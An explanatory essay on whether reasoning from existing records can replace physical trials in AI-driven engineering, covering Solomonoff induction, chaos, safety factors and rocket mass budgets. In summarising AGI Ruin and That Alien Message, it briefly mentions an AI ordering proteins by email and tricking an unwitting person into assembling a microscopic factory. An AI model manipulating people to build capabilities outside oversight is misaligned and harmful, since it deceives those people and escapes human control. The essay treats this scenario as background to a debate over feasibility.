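# Is intelligence or experience the limit on hard engineering?

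## What exactly is in dispute?

Engineers develop working machines partly by reasoning about what should work and partly by building and testing. People who forecast the effects of advanced AI disagree about how far reasoning can replace building and testing. Some expect a highly capable AI to design and build machines such as spacecraft with few trials or none. Others expect it to need much the same slow practical testing that people needed, however intelligent it is. The disagreement matters for how fast AI could change the physical world, because more computers can speed up reasoning but won't shorten a year-long endurance test unless somebody finds a way around it.

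Suppose a space agency asks a reasoner more able than any human engineer to design a probe, oversee its construction and guide it to Mars. The reasoner has read every published aerospace document, including textbooks, flight data, accident reports, materials handbooks, and standards for welding and wiring. But it has no workshop experience. It has never had a bolt shear, or seen an experienced technician reject a seal that met its specification. Would the probe reach Mars on the first launch, and how much hardware would the agency have to build and break beforehand?

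Commenters on Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, argued over nearly the same case, with a rocket in place of the probe. One side granted that a million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed would produce a design much faster than people could, but said that somebody would still have to build and test the rocket. No computer will simulate every atom in a launch, they argued, so the simulation has to simplify, and only a physical test can show whether the simplifications were the right ones. A supplier might also send the wrong specifications for a part, so that the real part behaves differently from the simulated one. The other side replied that people have already recorded huge amounts of data that an AI could use, and that nobody designs skyscrapers by building prototypes to see which collapse. They asked why, if more data can reduce the number of tests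 to one, it couldn't reduce it to zero.

### What the reasoner has and what it lacks

"Data" means several different things in that exchange. Intelligence, or general reasoning ability, is how much a mind correctly and usefully infers from a given body of data. If two engineers read the same flight log, the more intelligent one learns more from it. A trial is an attempt or test on real hardware, such as a launch or the firing of a small thruster on a bench, as opposed to a calculation or simulation. Recorded experience consists of the results of past trials that survive in documents, data, standards and software. The skyscraper's designers can use recorded experience instead of building prototypes that collapse, because other people long ago loaded steel and concrete until they broke and wrote down the results.

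Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, note that much of organizations' knowledge is tacit. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on that essay, adds trade secrets, which somebody has written down but will not share. The same worry came up in the rocket thread, where the concern was that information is scattered in small pieces throughout a company or industry, and that workers could not put some of it into words if asked. So the agency's reasoner has a great deal of intelligence and the published part of recorded experience, but it lacks the trade secrets and tacit knowledge, and it has run no trials of its own.

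The last term comes from economics. A binding constraint is the input where a small increase would raise output most, while increasing the other inputs would raise it little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, give an example in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A shopper spends two hours riding a horse to the store and back and one hour picking items off the shelves. Both steps are necessary, but the ride is the binding constraint at first. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to twelve minutes and the whole trip from three hours to 72 minutes, which makes the trip only two and a half times as fast. Picking is then the binding constraint. Another tenfold increase in travel speed would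 save less than eleven minutes, while picking twice as fast would save thirty.

If hard engineering requires both thinking and testing, two common arguments are weaker than they look. Evidence that every successful spacecraft needed trials doesn't show that a lack of trials is what limits spacecraft today. Similarly, cleverer engineers might do better today, but that wouldn't prove that a thousand times more cleverness would keep helping.

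Intelligence could well be the current limit on hard engineering. In *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's), Knight Lee (2024) suggests that people may be as bad at engineering as they are at mental arithmetic. Somebody had to invent the spear only once, and everyone else could copy it, so natural selection would have done little to favour inventors. Lee offers this as a guess, and there is no other engineering species to compare people with.

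Yudkowsky and Soares think their own grocery example overstates how much testing limits engineering. A faster car doesn't shorten the hour spent in the store, but better thinking can reduce the testing needed. A reasoner may notice that old observations already contain the answer. Failing that, it may find a quicker test that is about as reliable, run many cheap and unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. It may even skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. People on the other side don't deny that thinking can replace some testing. They disagree about how much thought it takes to save one trial, and whether, past some point, no amount of thought will save another.

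### Three claims

Much of the argument goes astray because people defend one claim and attack another. At least three are in circulation:

- (a) Reasoning with almost no data suffices.
- (b) Humanity's existing records suffice, with no new trials.
- (c) Success takes new trials, but far fewer than people needed.

For the Mars probe, (a) would mean that the reasoner didn't need the library either, and could work out physics and then spacecraft design from a few brief observations of the world. Under (b), it reads the library and sends off the drawings, and the probe works without anyone having fired a thruster on a bench first. Under (c), the agency fires some thrusters and perhaps loses a probe, but gets to Mars after a small fraction of the testing that human engineers went through. A fourth position rejects all three and holds that a new kind of machine takes about as many trials as it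 always did, at about the same pace.

The AI in (b) has inherited experience, because it has learned from human records. Other people burned the fuel and wrecked the hardware, and the AI gets the results. Thane Ruthenis, a defender of abstract reasoning, obscures this in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (2023) by writing of an AI that solves problems "without experience". A commenter under *Contra EY*, an essay of June 2022, compared two imaginary AIs. One appears in 1760 with little knowledge, and would need many experiments and a lot of time to find out what its world is made of. The other appears today and already knows about atoms. The two could be equally intelligent and differ only in the records they can learn from.

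So (b) could be true even if (a) is false. Someone who thinks that nobody could work out rocketry from a few video frames may still think that the aerospace literature contains enough information. (b) depends on whether the records contain what the job requires, and Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that for most jobs they do not. Reed says that most of what people have written about their work is description, commentary and advice, with no record of the steps. Learning from it is like training AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games. Aerospace may have better records than most fields because telemetry and test logs show what the hardware did, though they contain much less about what the technician did.

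Claim (c) covers an enormous range of views. A commenter under Ruthenis's essay illustrated it with a pinball machine that has worn patches and slightly faulty bumpers. A human player might need thousands of games to master it, while an AI with a good camera would need only enough play for the ball to cross the whole surface and strike the bumpers from various angles. No intelligence could play like an expert from a photograph alone, because the photograph does not show the faults. Many people on both sides could agree that intelligence can reduce the number of trials but never to zero, yet they might still disagree widely about how much AI would speed up research and development. The same commenter contrasted an AI that does 500 years of research and development in five weeks with one that takes 50 years, a difference of about five hundredfold.

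The phrase "on the first try" also causes confusion. When pressed on rockets, Ruthenis replied that one could build a rocket correctly the first time without full-scale prototypes by doing small experiments, some of which need not involve rockets. Ruthenis added that cost is the only reason engineers rarely work this way. But small experiments on hardware are trials, so a rocket that flies on its first launch after a thousand bench tests supports (c) and is no evidence for (b), even if it can be described as "right first time".

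### Who has held what since 2008

Claim (a) goes back to *That Alien Message*, a short story Yudkowsky published in May 2008. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes one bit per second. Over decades, the bits form a few still pictures of another universe. People spend ten years on each picture and work out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky draws the moral that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He argues that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

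That claim is more careful than its reputation suggests. The theory would be one hypothesis among others, perhaps ranked below Newton's. The story also stops being about (a) before anybody builds anything. Near the end, the humans get into the aliens' computer network and read a handful of their physics papers, learning more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. They then design machines in simulation and trick an alien into mixing the ingredients, and the machines work. The engineering therefore relies on trials that others ran, as in (b).

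Later that year, in *Thinkism*, an essay on the blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that this belief confuses intelligence with work. No mind, he wrote, could discover how the human body works by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, or study every past experiment on nuclear fission and produce a working fusion reactor in a day. He therefore rejected (b). In his view, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and experiments on living things take calendar time. Yet Kelly had no doubt that a superhuman AI would speed science up, which is compatible with (c). *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later report by Yudkowsky, discusses whether the tools for sensing and handling the world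 would hold back a very fast thinker.

The argument resumed in June 2022 after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In one scenario, an AI orders custom proteins by email and gets an unwitting person to mix them into the beginnings of a microscopic factory. *Contra EY* appeared about a week later and objected to the unstated assumption that all this would work without trial and error. The essay distinguishes improvements from novelties. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, but it could draw on decades of earlier aircraft. The Wright brothers had little to draw on and took four years to get a prototype into the air, and mass production came 23 years after that. From such cases *Contra EY* concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years to build machines that free it from relying on human hands, no matter how smart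 it is. This comes close to rejecting (c) along with the other two. Several commenters disagreed with that conclusion. One agreed that a major new technology would take an AI a lot of trial and error, but doubted that the AI would be as slow about it as people are.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), made a useful distinction that same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but said they can still learn from experiments before it. Similarly, the probe launches only once, but engineers can test its valves on the ground as often as they like. In 2023, a computational physicist argued in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that the passage about the apple was wrong or at least misleading.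 The central idea of Ruthenis's essay, published the same year, is that practice helps only by revealing how a domain works, so anyone who can find that out another way needs no practice. Critics replied that engineers usually find it out by working with the hardware.

By 2025 the two camps' written positions were closer than their rhetoric implied. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement concedes that even a civilization of brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for experimental results. It mostly defends (c) and treats (b) as true "sometimes". Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* (2026) goes further in stressing how much human engineers benefit from a second attempt. For example, NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but still lost contact with Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit.

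Reed's essay, from May 2026, moved the dispute to an earlier stage. Reed thinks that AI systems confined to a data centre could not become superhuman at most practical work, because they would have nothing real to practise on. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports Reed's view alongside that of Tom Davidson, who expects the market to supply whatever data AI companies are willing to pay for. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that the shortage of good data would slow an intelligence explosion, but argues that it would not stop one.

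The forecasts still disagree. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that this is because each camp has a ready explanation of the other's mistake. Those who expect slow change say that enthusiasts always predict a revolution and overlook the obstacles. Those who expect fast change say that sceptics always assume bottlenecks, but that a specific bottleneck, once examined, still leaves progress much faster than today's. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, published in July 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, says that forecasts of near-light-speed spacecraft within a few years take it for granted that the world is mainly short of very able workers. Epoch AI doubts that anyone has shown this, and found only one public attempt to estimate how long a particular technology would take to develop with a given supply of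 AI labour.

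## How much can reasoning get from existing data?

Thane Ruthenis made the fullest case that a good enough reasoner could do without practice, in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. The argument begins with what people get out of practice, which is a stock of rules of thumb. A carpenter who wants to put a screw near the end of a board without splitting it, for example, drills a small hole first. From there the argument takes five steps:

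1. A rule of thumb records a statistical connection between actions and results in some environment.
2. The environment's structure, meaning how it responds to whatever anyone does in it, fixes those connections.
3. Anyone who knows the structure and the goal can therefore work out the rule.
4. So practice is useful only because it reveals the structure.
5. People can learn the structure in other ways, so practice isn't strictly necessary.

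Ruthenis illustrates this with noughts and crosses. Someone who had forgotten the game and heard the rules again would see at once that the centre square is a good opening move, without playing a game. Ruthenis thinks people overrate practice because it is usually the easiest way to find out how something works, and because human brains run practised habits much faster than deliberate reasoning. For example, nobody wins a brawl by reasoning about each muscle. A superintelligent AI would have far more capacity for deliberate reasoning.

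The first four steps hold up fairly well, though step 3 can take a lot of work. AlphaZero started with the complete rules of chess and still played millions of games against itself. Those games used no data from the outside world, which supports Ruthenis's argument, but the answer was far from immediate.

The problem is in step 5. Unlike noughts and crosses, a new rocket engine doesn't come with a rulebook. One commenter on the essay complained that Ruthenis had assumed the structure was known, when believers in practice think people must learn it from experience. The commenter also pointed out that the essay contained no example of a major physical technology developed without practice. Ruthenis admitted skipping over domains whose structure is hidden, and replied that small experiments can reveal it.

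Those experiments are trials too. The reply also depends on general laws being enough to design from, which another commenter doubted. Planets follow a very simple model, but the commenter thought that rocket engines did not, so engineers have to experiment to find simplifications they can trust. The exchange doesn't settle how much data a reasoner needs, or whether people have already collected it.

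### An ideal predictor

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out how little data a perfect reasoner would need. *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning* describes his predictor, which reads a stream of bits and gives a probability for each next bit. Its prediction is a weighted average over every computer program that could have produced the bits so far. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length, so shorter programs count for more.

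Solomonoff proved that this predictor's errors have a finite total, however long the stream runs. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) states the theorem in this form:

expected total of (M − μ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

Here μ is the true probability that the next bit is a 1, M is the predictor's probability, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. If K is 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the total is at most about 347.

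The limit on total squared error also limits the number of wrong guesses if the environment involves no chance, so that someone who knows the program can predict every bit with certainty. A predictor that guesses a bit wrongly must have given the right answer a probability of one half or less, so its squared error on that bit is at least a quarter. A total squared error of 347 therefore allows at most about 1,386 wrong guesses, even in an endless stream. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same limit as roughly 1.4 times the length of the program.

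This supports Ruthenis's position. The number of mistakes caused by ignorance depends on how complicated the unknown is, so a simple unknown causes few mistakes even if it governs a billion events. But the theorem doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so one could happen on launch day.

The guarantee also rests on strong assumptions. A computer program, possibly one that uses random coin flips, must be able to generate the environment, and the predictor must have that program among its hypotheses. The guarantee is much weaker if only some of the bits follow a rule and the rest follow none that a computer could describe. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, note that the bound on squared error then grows exponentially with the length of the rule. The predictor is also at a disadvantage compared with a real engineer, because it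 can't choose experiments.

How much a reasoner can learn from data also depends heavily on its prior knowledge. The length of a description depends on the programming language, and Solomonoff warned that a predictor with an unsuitable language would learn very slowly. He compared having no prior information to having no food, water or air. A reasoner that has read the aerospace library has much less left to learn, because the library already contains most of the description.

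No real computer can achieve the bound in every environment. The predictor has to run every possible program, some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. Solomonoff also proved that any predictor that meets the bound must be impossible to compute, so a cleverer design won't solve the problem. Real computers can only approximate the ideal predictor, and unlike with an approximation of the square root of two, nobody can ever put a useful limit on the error. This didn't trouble Solomonoff, because people can measure how well an approximation predicts by checking it against data. When the predictions are about a new kind of machine, though, somebody has to run trials to get that data.

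*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a predictor can be close to ideal on average across environments, weighted by the probability the ideal predictor gives them, and still do far worse than the ideal in a rare one. Suppose its total shortfall, averaged this way, is a millionth of a bit, and the ideal predictor gives some environment a weight of one in a billion. On the paper's measure, the ideal predictor's total error there would be at most about 21, while the approximate predictor's could reach 500. An AI trained on human records might therefore do very well on familiar engineering and badly on a machine unlike anything in the records, which is the kind of machine the optimistic forecasts depend on.

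### Fewer trials, but not none

An engineer can learn more than a passive observer by choosing which tests to run. Suppose a thruster keeps losing pressure on the test stand, and there are 1,024 possible explanations, all equally likely. Checking them one at a time would take about 512 trials on average. An engineer who can devise tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations would need only ten, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one.

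The engineer can even run all ten tests at once, which still takes ten trials but only one wait for results. To do this, the engineer numbers the explanations from 0 to 1,023, writes each number as ten binary digits, and uses each test to find one digit of the true explanation's number.

Better thinking therefore cuts the number of tests by a factor of fifty, but it can't bring the average below ten if each test gives only a yes or a no. Better instruments would help, since five tests would be enough if each had four distinguishable results, and one would be enough if it had 1,024. No tests are needed only if the existing records already rule out 1,023 of the 1,024 explanations.

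Real faults are harder to diagnose because there may be no test that splits the possibilities in half, a test can give a misleading result, and the true cause may not be on anybody's list. More intelligence helps with all three problems, most obviously with listing the possible causes.

### Trading thought for tests

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways a fast thinker could reduce testing by thinking more. Five have come up already: rereading old observations, finding quicker tests, running many unreliable tests side by side, combining experiments, and building for all ten best guesses. The sixth is to build something that does the experiments faster. Instead of ordering drugs from a laboratory one by one, an AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them.

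People already use AI to speed up experiments. At Yale, Anthropic's Claude controls the laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom and collects the results. One night's run produces what would take a person a week, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*

Of the six ways, only rereading old observations and building for every likely answer can eliminate a trial altogether. Rereading works only if somebody recorded the answer. Building for ten possibilities means including equipment for nine that never arise, which is a serious drawback on a spacecraft, where mass is tightly limited. It also fails if the true answer isn't among the ten. The other four ways still require trials but make them quicker or more informative. The list therefore mostly supports the claim that AI will need far fewer or faster trials, and offers only limited support for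 the claim that it will need none.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the Human Genome Project to show what happens when clever people keep working on whatever is slowing them down. Planners expected the project to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It came in $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. That acceleration is impressive, but the whole project still took thirteen years.

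### Einstein's evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares's main case study for reasoning from old data is general relativity. The theory predicts that starlight passing the Sun bends twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives. Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington confirmed this during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this test took eight years to arrive, and that the wait delayed nothing because the theory was already clearly correct. It explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

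The figure of eight years is doubtful. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. Eight years is right only if the count starts in 1911, when he published a prediction of the bending that was half the correct size. He corrected that mistake by reasoning, before anyone had measured the effect, but an engineer who had relied on the 1911 figure would have built something wrong.

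The evidence from Mercury is stronger. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay by a theoretical physicist, explains that astronomers had known for decades of a discrepancy of about 43 arcseconds per century in the planet's orbit. Einstein's theory gave that number with nothing adjusted to make it fit. The physicist still gives more weight to a result that a theory predicts in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that only a civilization prone to hindsight and cheating needs such a rule. They have a point, because a theory with nothing to adjust is hard to fit to a known result. But physicists have several theories of quantum gravity and no experiment that favours one of them, and a cleverer reader of the same data might just add another.

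Astronomers at the time had the same data, but they blamed Mercury's orbit on a hidden planet, which they called Vulcan. That was a sensible guess, since an oddity in the orbit of Uranus had led to the discovery of Neptune in the same way. In a position paper summarized in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that a system that learns only by reducing its prediction errors would have added the planet too, because Newton's physics fitted almost everything else. Einstein reached his theory by imagining how it would feel to fall freely. If Zahavy is right, Einstein's case shows that very little data can be enough for the right mind, and that a machine could be excellent at fitting data without being that kind of mind.

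Attempts to test this on machines haven't settled it. Berecki's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, a Croatian news item from September 2026, reports that in a project called Machina Mirabilis, an AI limited to early twentieth-century knowledge failed to discover relativity or quantum physics. But AI models trained only on old text are tiny, so their failure is weak evidence about what a much larger one could do. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), for example, lists one with a cutoff of 1900 that has 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns.

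Modern systems are already very good at working out the consequences of known theory. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world-class expert most of a day. The model did about as well without internet access. However, the problems called for known methods rather than a new theory.

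General relativity is also a poor model for hard engineering. Einstein had two centuries of other people's astronomy and mathematics to draw on, so his case supports reasoning from inherited records, not from almost nothing. A description of a working spacecraft is also far longer than the theory, which fits on a postcard. The quick tests that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, such as comparing clocks on satellites, require someone to have built satellites first. The wait for the eclipse was harmless partly because nobody in 1915 was building a machine that depended on the answer.

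### Details that no record contains

Some facts aren't in the records because they concern one particular object. The commenter who brought up the worn pinball table argued against Ruthenis that no database contains the dents in that table. Similarly, if one of the Mars probe's valves left the factory with a burr inside, somebody has to inspect the valve or run it to find out. Ruthenis and the commenter both accept that sensors can replace a lot of practice, and a good sensor may find the burr without a test firing, but its reading is still new data.

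Ruthenis replied that the laws of physics are different. They are much simpler than the surface of a table, and everything that happens gives some evidence about them. His example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It largely solved a famous problem using data that people already had, so the data must have contained the answer that people had failed to extract. He suspects the same is true of designing nanotechnology, though he calls this an informal judgement.

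AlphaFold is the best evidence in this exchange that existing records can hold more information than people get out of them. But DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 protein structures, each a solved example of the same problem. Laboratories around the world had been working these out by experiment and depositing them in a shared archive since 1971. Nobody has a collection like that for nanoscale factories, and space agencies have sent only a few dozen missions to Mars. AlphaFold's success therefore suggests that how much reasoning can get from a field's existing data depends on how many solved examples the field has and how closely the new problem resembles them.

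Predicting a shape is also only one step toward a working product. Another commenter noted that machine learning already helps drug companies choose promising molecules, but that most of these still fail, usually in tests on rats and mice.

### Chaos and the pinball table

Chaos limits prediction in a different way, even for a mind that knows all the laws of physics and every dent in the pinball table. A system is chaotic if small errors in what anyone knows about it grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated this growth for an idealized table with three round bumpers, 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm apart.

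Imagine two balls that approach a bumper on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved surface at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in direction is at least d/R, where R is the bumper's radius. Reflection doubles that angle. By the time the balls have crossed the gap L to the next bumper, they are at least (2L/R) × d apart. With Heninger's figures, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, it grows like this:

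| Bounces | Error in position, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After twelve bounces, the error in the ball's predicted position is larger than the radius of a bumper, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics rules out a much more accurate initial measurement, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

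Better instruments help surprisingly little. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it at the fourth bounce. Placing it a million times more precisely would add only eight more bounces. Heninger and Johnson make the same point more generally in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, where they argue that returns grow only with the logarithm of precision. They say weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

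That still leaves a lot for intelligence to do. Heninger observes that professional pinball players do far better than beginners by avoiding the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that brings it back. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay similarly noted that people cope with weather mostly by building things that survive whatever weather comes. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans, even though they plan successfully all the time. It also notes that people can control some chaotic systems. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, normally swings unpredictably, but a rapid vibration can hold it upright.

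A designer can often choose a machine whose behaviour doesn't depend on tiny errors. Where that is impossible, somebody or something has to keep measuring the system and correcting it. One commenter pointed out that a chaotic system will drift from the plan as soon as its controller loses contact.

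## Why do some fields forgive errors and others not?

Designers in some fields have much less freedom than others to avoid depending on small details. Error tolerance is how far a field lets people be wrong and still succeed. It has four parts:

- Margin is how far a quantity can differ from its designed value before the machine fails. If a beam can hold 20 tonnes and the designer expects 10, the real load can be twice the estimate.
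- The cost of a failed attempt includes money, time and lives.
- Repairability is how far people can put a fault right afterwards and so rescue the attempt.
- Feedback is how quickly and accurately people find out that something has gone wrong, and what it was.

The ability to repair a system and the feedback that reveals its faults can fail separately. A commenter under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compared two Mars missions that NASA lost. Controllers of the Viking 1 lander lost their only channel for sending a correction. On Mars Observer, vapour built up for 11 months without any sensor showing a problem.

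A field can also be forgiving in one way and harsh in another. Software often has almost no margin for error, since one wrong character can stop a program from running. But a failed run does almost no damage, and the programmer can read the error message, fix the line and try again within a minute. Engineers can't test a bridge design by building it and seeing whether it collapses, but they can leave a margin for error by using more steel than the calculations require.

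Jet engines are forgiving of errors in some ways but not others. Isegoria's *Why it's so hard to build a jet engine* (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter, who explains that an airline engine needs parts that are extremely strong, light and resistant to heat, and must run for tens of thousands of hours between overhauls. Only a handful of companies make them. The design leaves little margin for error, but the maker can run an engine on a test stand, take it apart and change it. Feedback on endurance takes longer, because 10,000 hours is nearly fourteen months of continuous running.

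The table compares five fields. Its entries are rough judgements about typical projects, and there are exceptions, such as the software in a pacemaker.

| Field | Margin | Cost of a failed attempt | Repairability | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Thin | Usually tiny | High: programmers send out a correction | Seconds for most faults, though rare ones can hide for years |
| Bridges | Wide: engineers can add steel | Very high, including lives | Fairly high: crews can strengthen a weak bridge | Inspectors can find cracks, but the worst storm may not come for decades |
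| Computer chips | Thin in timing and power | High: months of delay and a new production run | Low, though software can work around some faults | Slow until the first chips arrive, then fast and detailed |
| Medicines | Varies with the gap between a helpful and a harmful dose | High: harm to patients and years of lost work | Doctors can stop the drug but cannot always undo the harm | Slow and noisy, because patients differ |
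| Space probes | Thin: every kilogram counts | Very high: often the whole mission | Low: mostly new software and backup equipment | Only what the sensors on board can measure |

Space probes do badly on all four. Even earlier missions provide less feedback than one might expect. Nearly every deep-space probe is a custom build, whereas GPS satellites use two or three standard designs, according to Hackaday's *Steve Collins When Things Go Wrong in Space* (2017). Twins such as Voyager 1 and 2 are the exceptions. Oil equipment on the seabed is also hard to repair. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) compares it with spacecraft, where maintenance also cannot make up for low reliability.

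### Safety factors

Engineers create margin on purpose with safety factors. They estimate the limit load, the largest load they expect a structure to meet in its service life. Then they multiply it by the factor and design the structure to survive the result. With a limit load of 10 tonnes and a factor of 1.5, a part has to hold 15 tonnes. The extra 5 tonnes cover a strong gust, a weak batch of metal or a bad simplification in the calculations, and the engineers don't need to know which will occur.

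US rules set the safety factor at 1.5 for both airliners (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) and large helicopters (eCFR, the current online edition). NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) requires at least 1.4 against breaking for metal structures. The spacecraft figure is lower, probably because mass is so expensive in space, even though most spacecraft can't be brought in for repair. In return, NASA demands more knowledge. Engineers may use its factors only if they have defined the loads well, know how their materials behave and control the manufacturing to aerospace standards.

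Other rules also require extra margin where knowledge is lacking. For small aeroplanes, the eCFR requires an additional safety factor for any part whose critical design value is uncertain or whose manufacture varies appreciably. The European space standards body, ECSS (2019), has one factor for how well a mathematical model represents reality and another for how mature the design is.

Some factors depend on whether anyone tests the structure. This gives a rough price, in extra strength, for skipping the test. The examples below come from NASA's standard and from Sandia National Laboratories' *Mechanical Specification*:

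| Hardware | Factor with testing | Factor without testing |
|---|---|---|
| Metal, Sandia | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Bonded joints, Sandia | 1.73 | 2.30 |
| Unpressurized glass on robotic missions, NASA | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Under Sandia's rules, then, an untested metal part has to be a third stronger than a tested one. NASA also lets some metal structures fly without a strength test. These generally need a larger safety factor, and the project must also give further reasons for skipping the test. For example, the structure may be simple enough for engineers to see exactly how the load passes through it, or it may closely resemble an earlier structure that passed its tests and behaved as the calculations predicted. This official policy comes close to claim (b), that existing records suffice, though only for familiar kinds of structure.

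The records are much less help with glass. NASA warns that published strength values can be misleading and almost never apply to its projects. How much load a piece of glass can carry depends on its flaws, the moisture around it and how long the load lasts.

A safety factor also means something only while the design works as intended. On space shuttle flights before Challenger broke up in 1986, hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets. In one case the erosion went a third as deep as a cut that had made a ring fail in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. In an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that a bridge with a safety factor of three carries its expected load without damage. If that load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the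 design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, and nobody understood the erosion well enough to predict how deep it would go next time.

Safety factors also help explain why nobody has to build prototype skyscrapers. Designers can add enough steel and concrete to cover much of what the records leave out, so they don't rely on records alone. Success with skyscrapers is therefore weak evidence that records alone would be enough for a rocket.

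### The mass budget of a rocket

Extra steel in a bridge costs money, but unless the span is very long, the bridge can easily carry the added weight. A rocket has to accelerate every kilogram of itself. The rocket equation gives the share of the liftoff mass that remains once the propellant has gone:

remaining share = e^(−required speed / exhaust speed)

Getting to low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. The exhaust of a good kerosene engine leaves at about 3.5 km/s. By the rocket equation, a single-stage rocket then has only e^(−9.4/3.5), or 6.8%, of its liftoff mass for tanks, engines, wiring and payload.

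If the structure, including the engines, takes 5.8 of those 6.8 percentage points, one is left for the payload. If the structure then turns out 10% too heavy, it takes another 0.58 points, which is more than half the payload. At about 18% overweight, there is no payload left. The engine needs to be just as close to its design, because exhaust that is 1% slower than planned reduces the payload by nearly a fifth.

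The designer of such a rocket can't make up for ignorance with extra metal. Raising the safety factor from NASA's 1.4 to the 2.0 that Sandia requires for untested metal means making parts 43% stronger. Even if only half of the structure's mass rose in proportion, the added metal would equal 1.2% of the rocket's mass, more than its payload.

Hydrogen fuel gives a faster exhaust, but it doesn't solve the problem. *The Cold Equations of Spaceflight* (2005), an opinion piece, puts the share of mass left for everything except propellant at about 8%. The second and third stages of the Saturn V moon rocket had an empty mass of about 10%, and they carried no equipment for returning to Earth. *Single stage to orbit mass budgets derived from propellant density* estimates that propulsion hardware and leftover propellant must make up about half of the mass that reaches orbit.

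No single-stage rocket has reached orbit from Earth. NASA and Lockheed Martin's X-33 was a prototype meant to show that the technology was ready. *Why the X-33 VentureStar Gave SSTO a Bad Name* (Ehrlich, 2009) says the prime directive for such vehicles is to keep the weight out. One of the X-33's composite fuel tanks failed in a test in November 1999 when its surface separated, and the partners agreed to switch to aluminium. NASA announced in February 2001 that it would provide no more money, according to *Statement of Allen Li before the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics*. The X-33 illustrates a second way a thin margin hurts, which is by pushing designers towards lighter materials, often those with the shortest record of use.

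Rockets that reach orbit drop their empty tanks and engines on the way. If the designer splits the imaginary rocket into two stages that each supply half the speed, and keeps the same ratio of structure to propellant, the payload rises from 1% of liftoff mass to about 4.6%. A structure 10% too heavy then reduces the payload by only about 4%. These figures are optimistic because real stages need extra hardware, but the improvement is still large.

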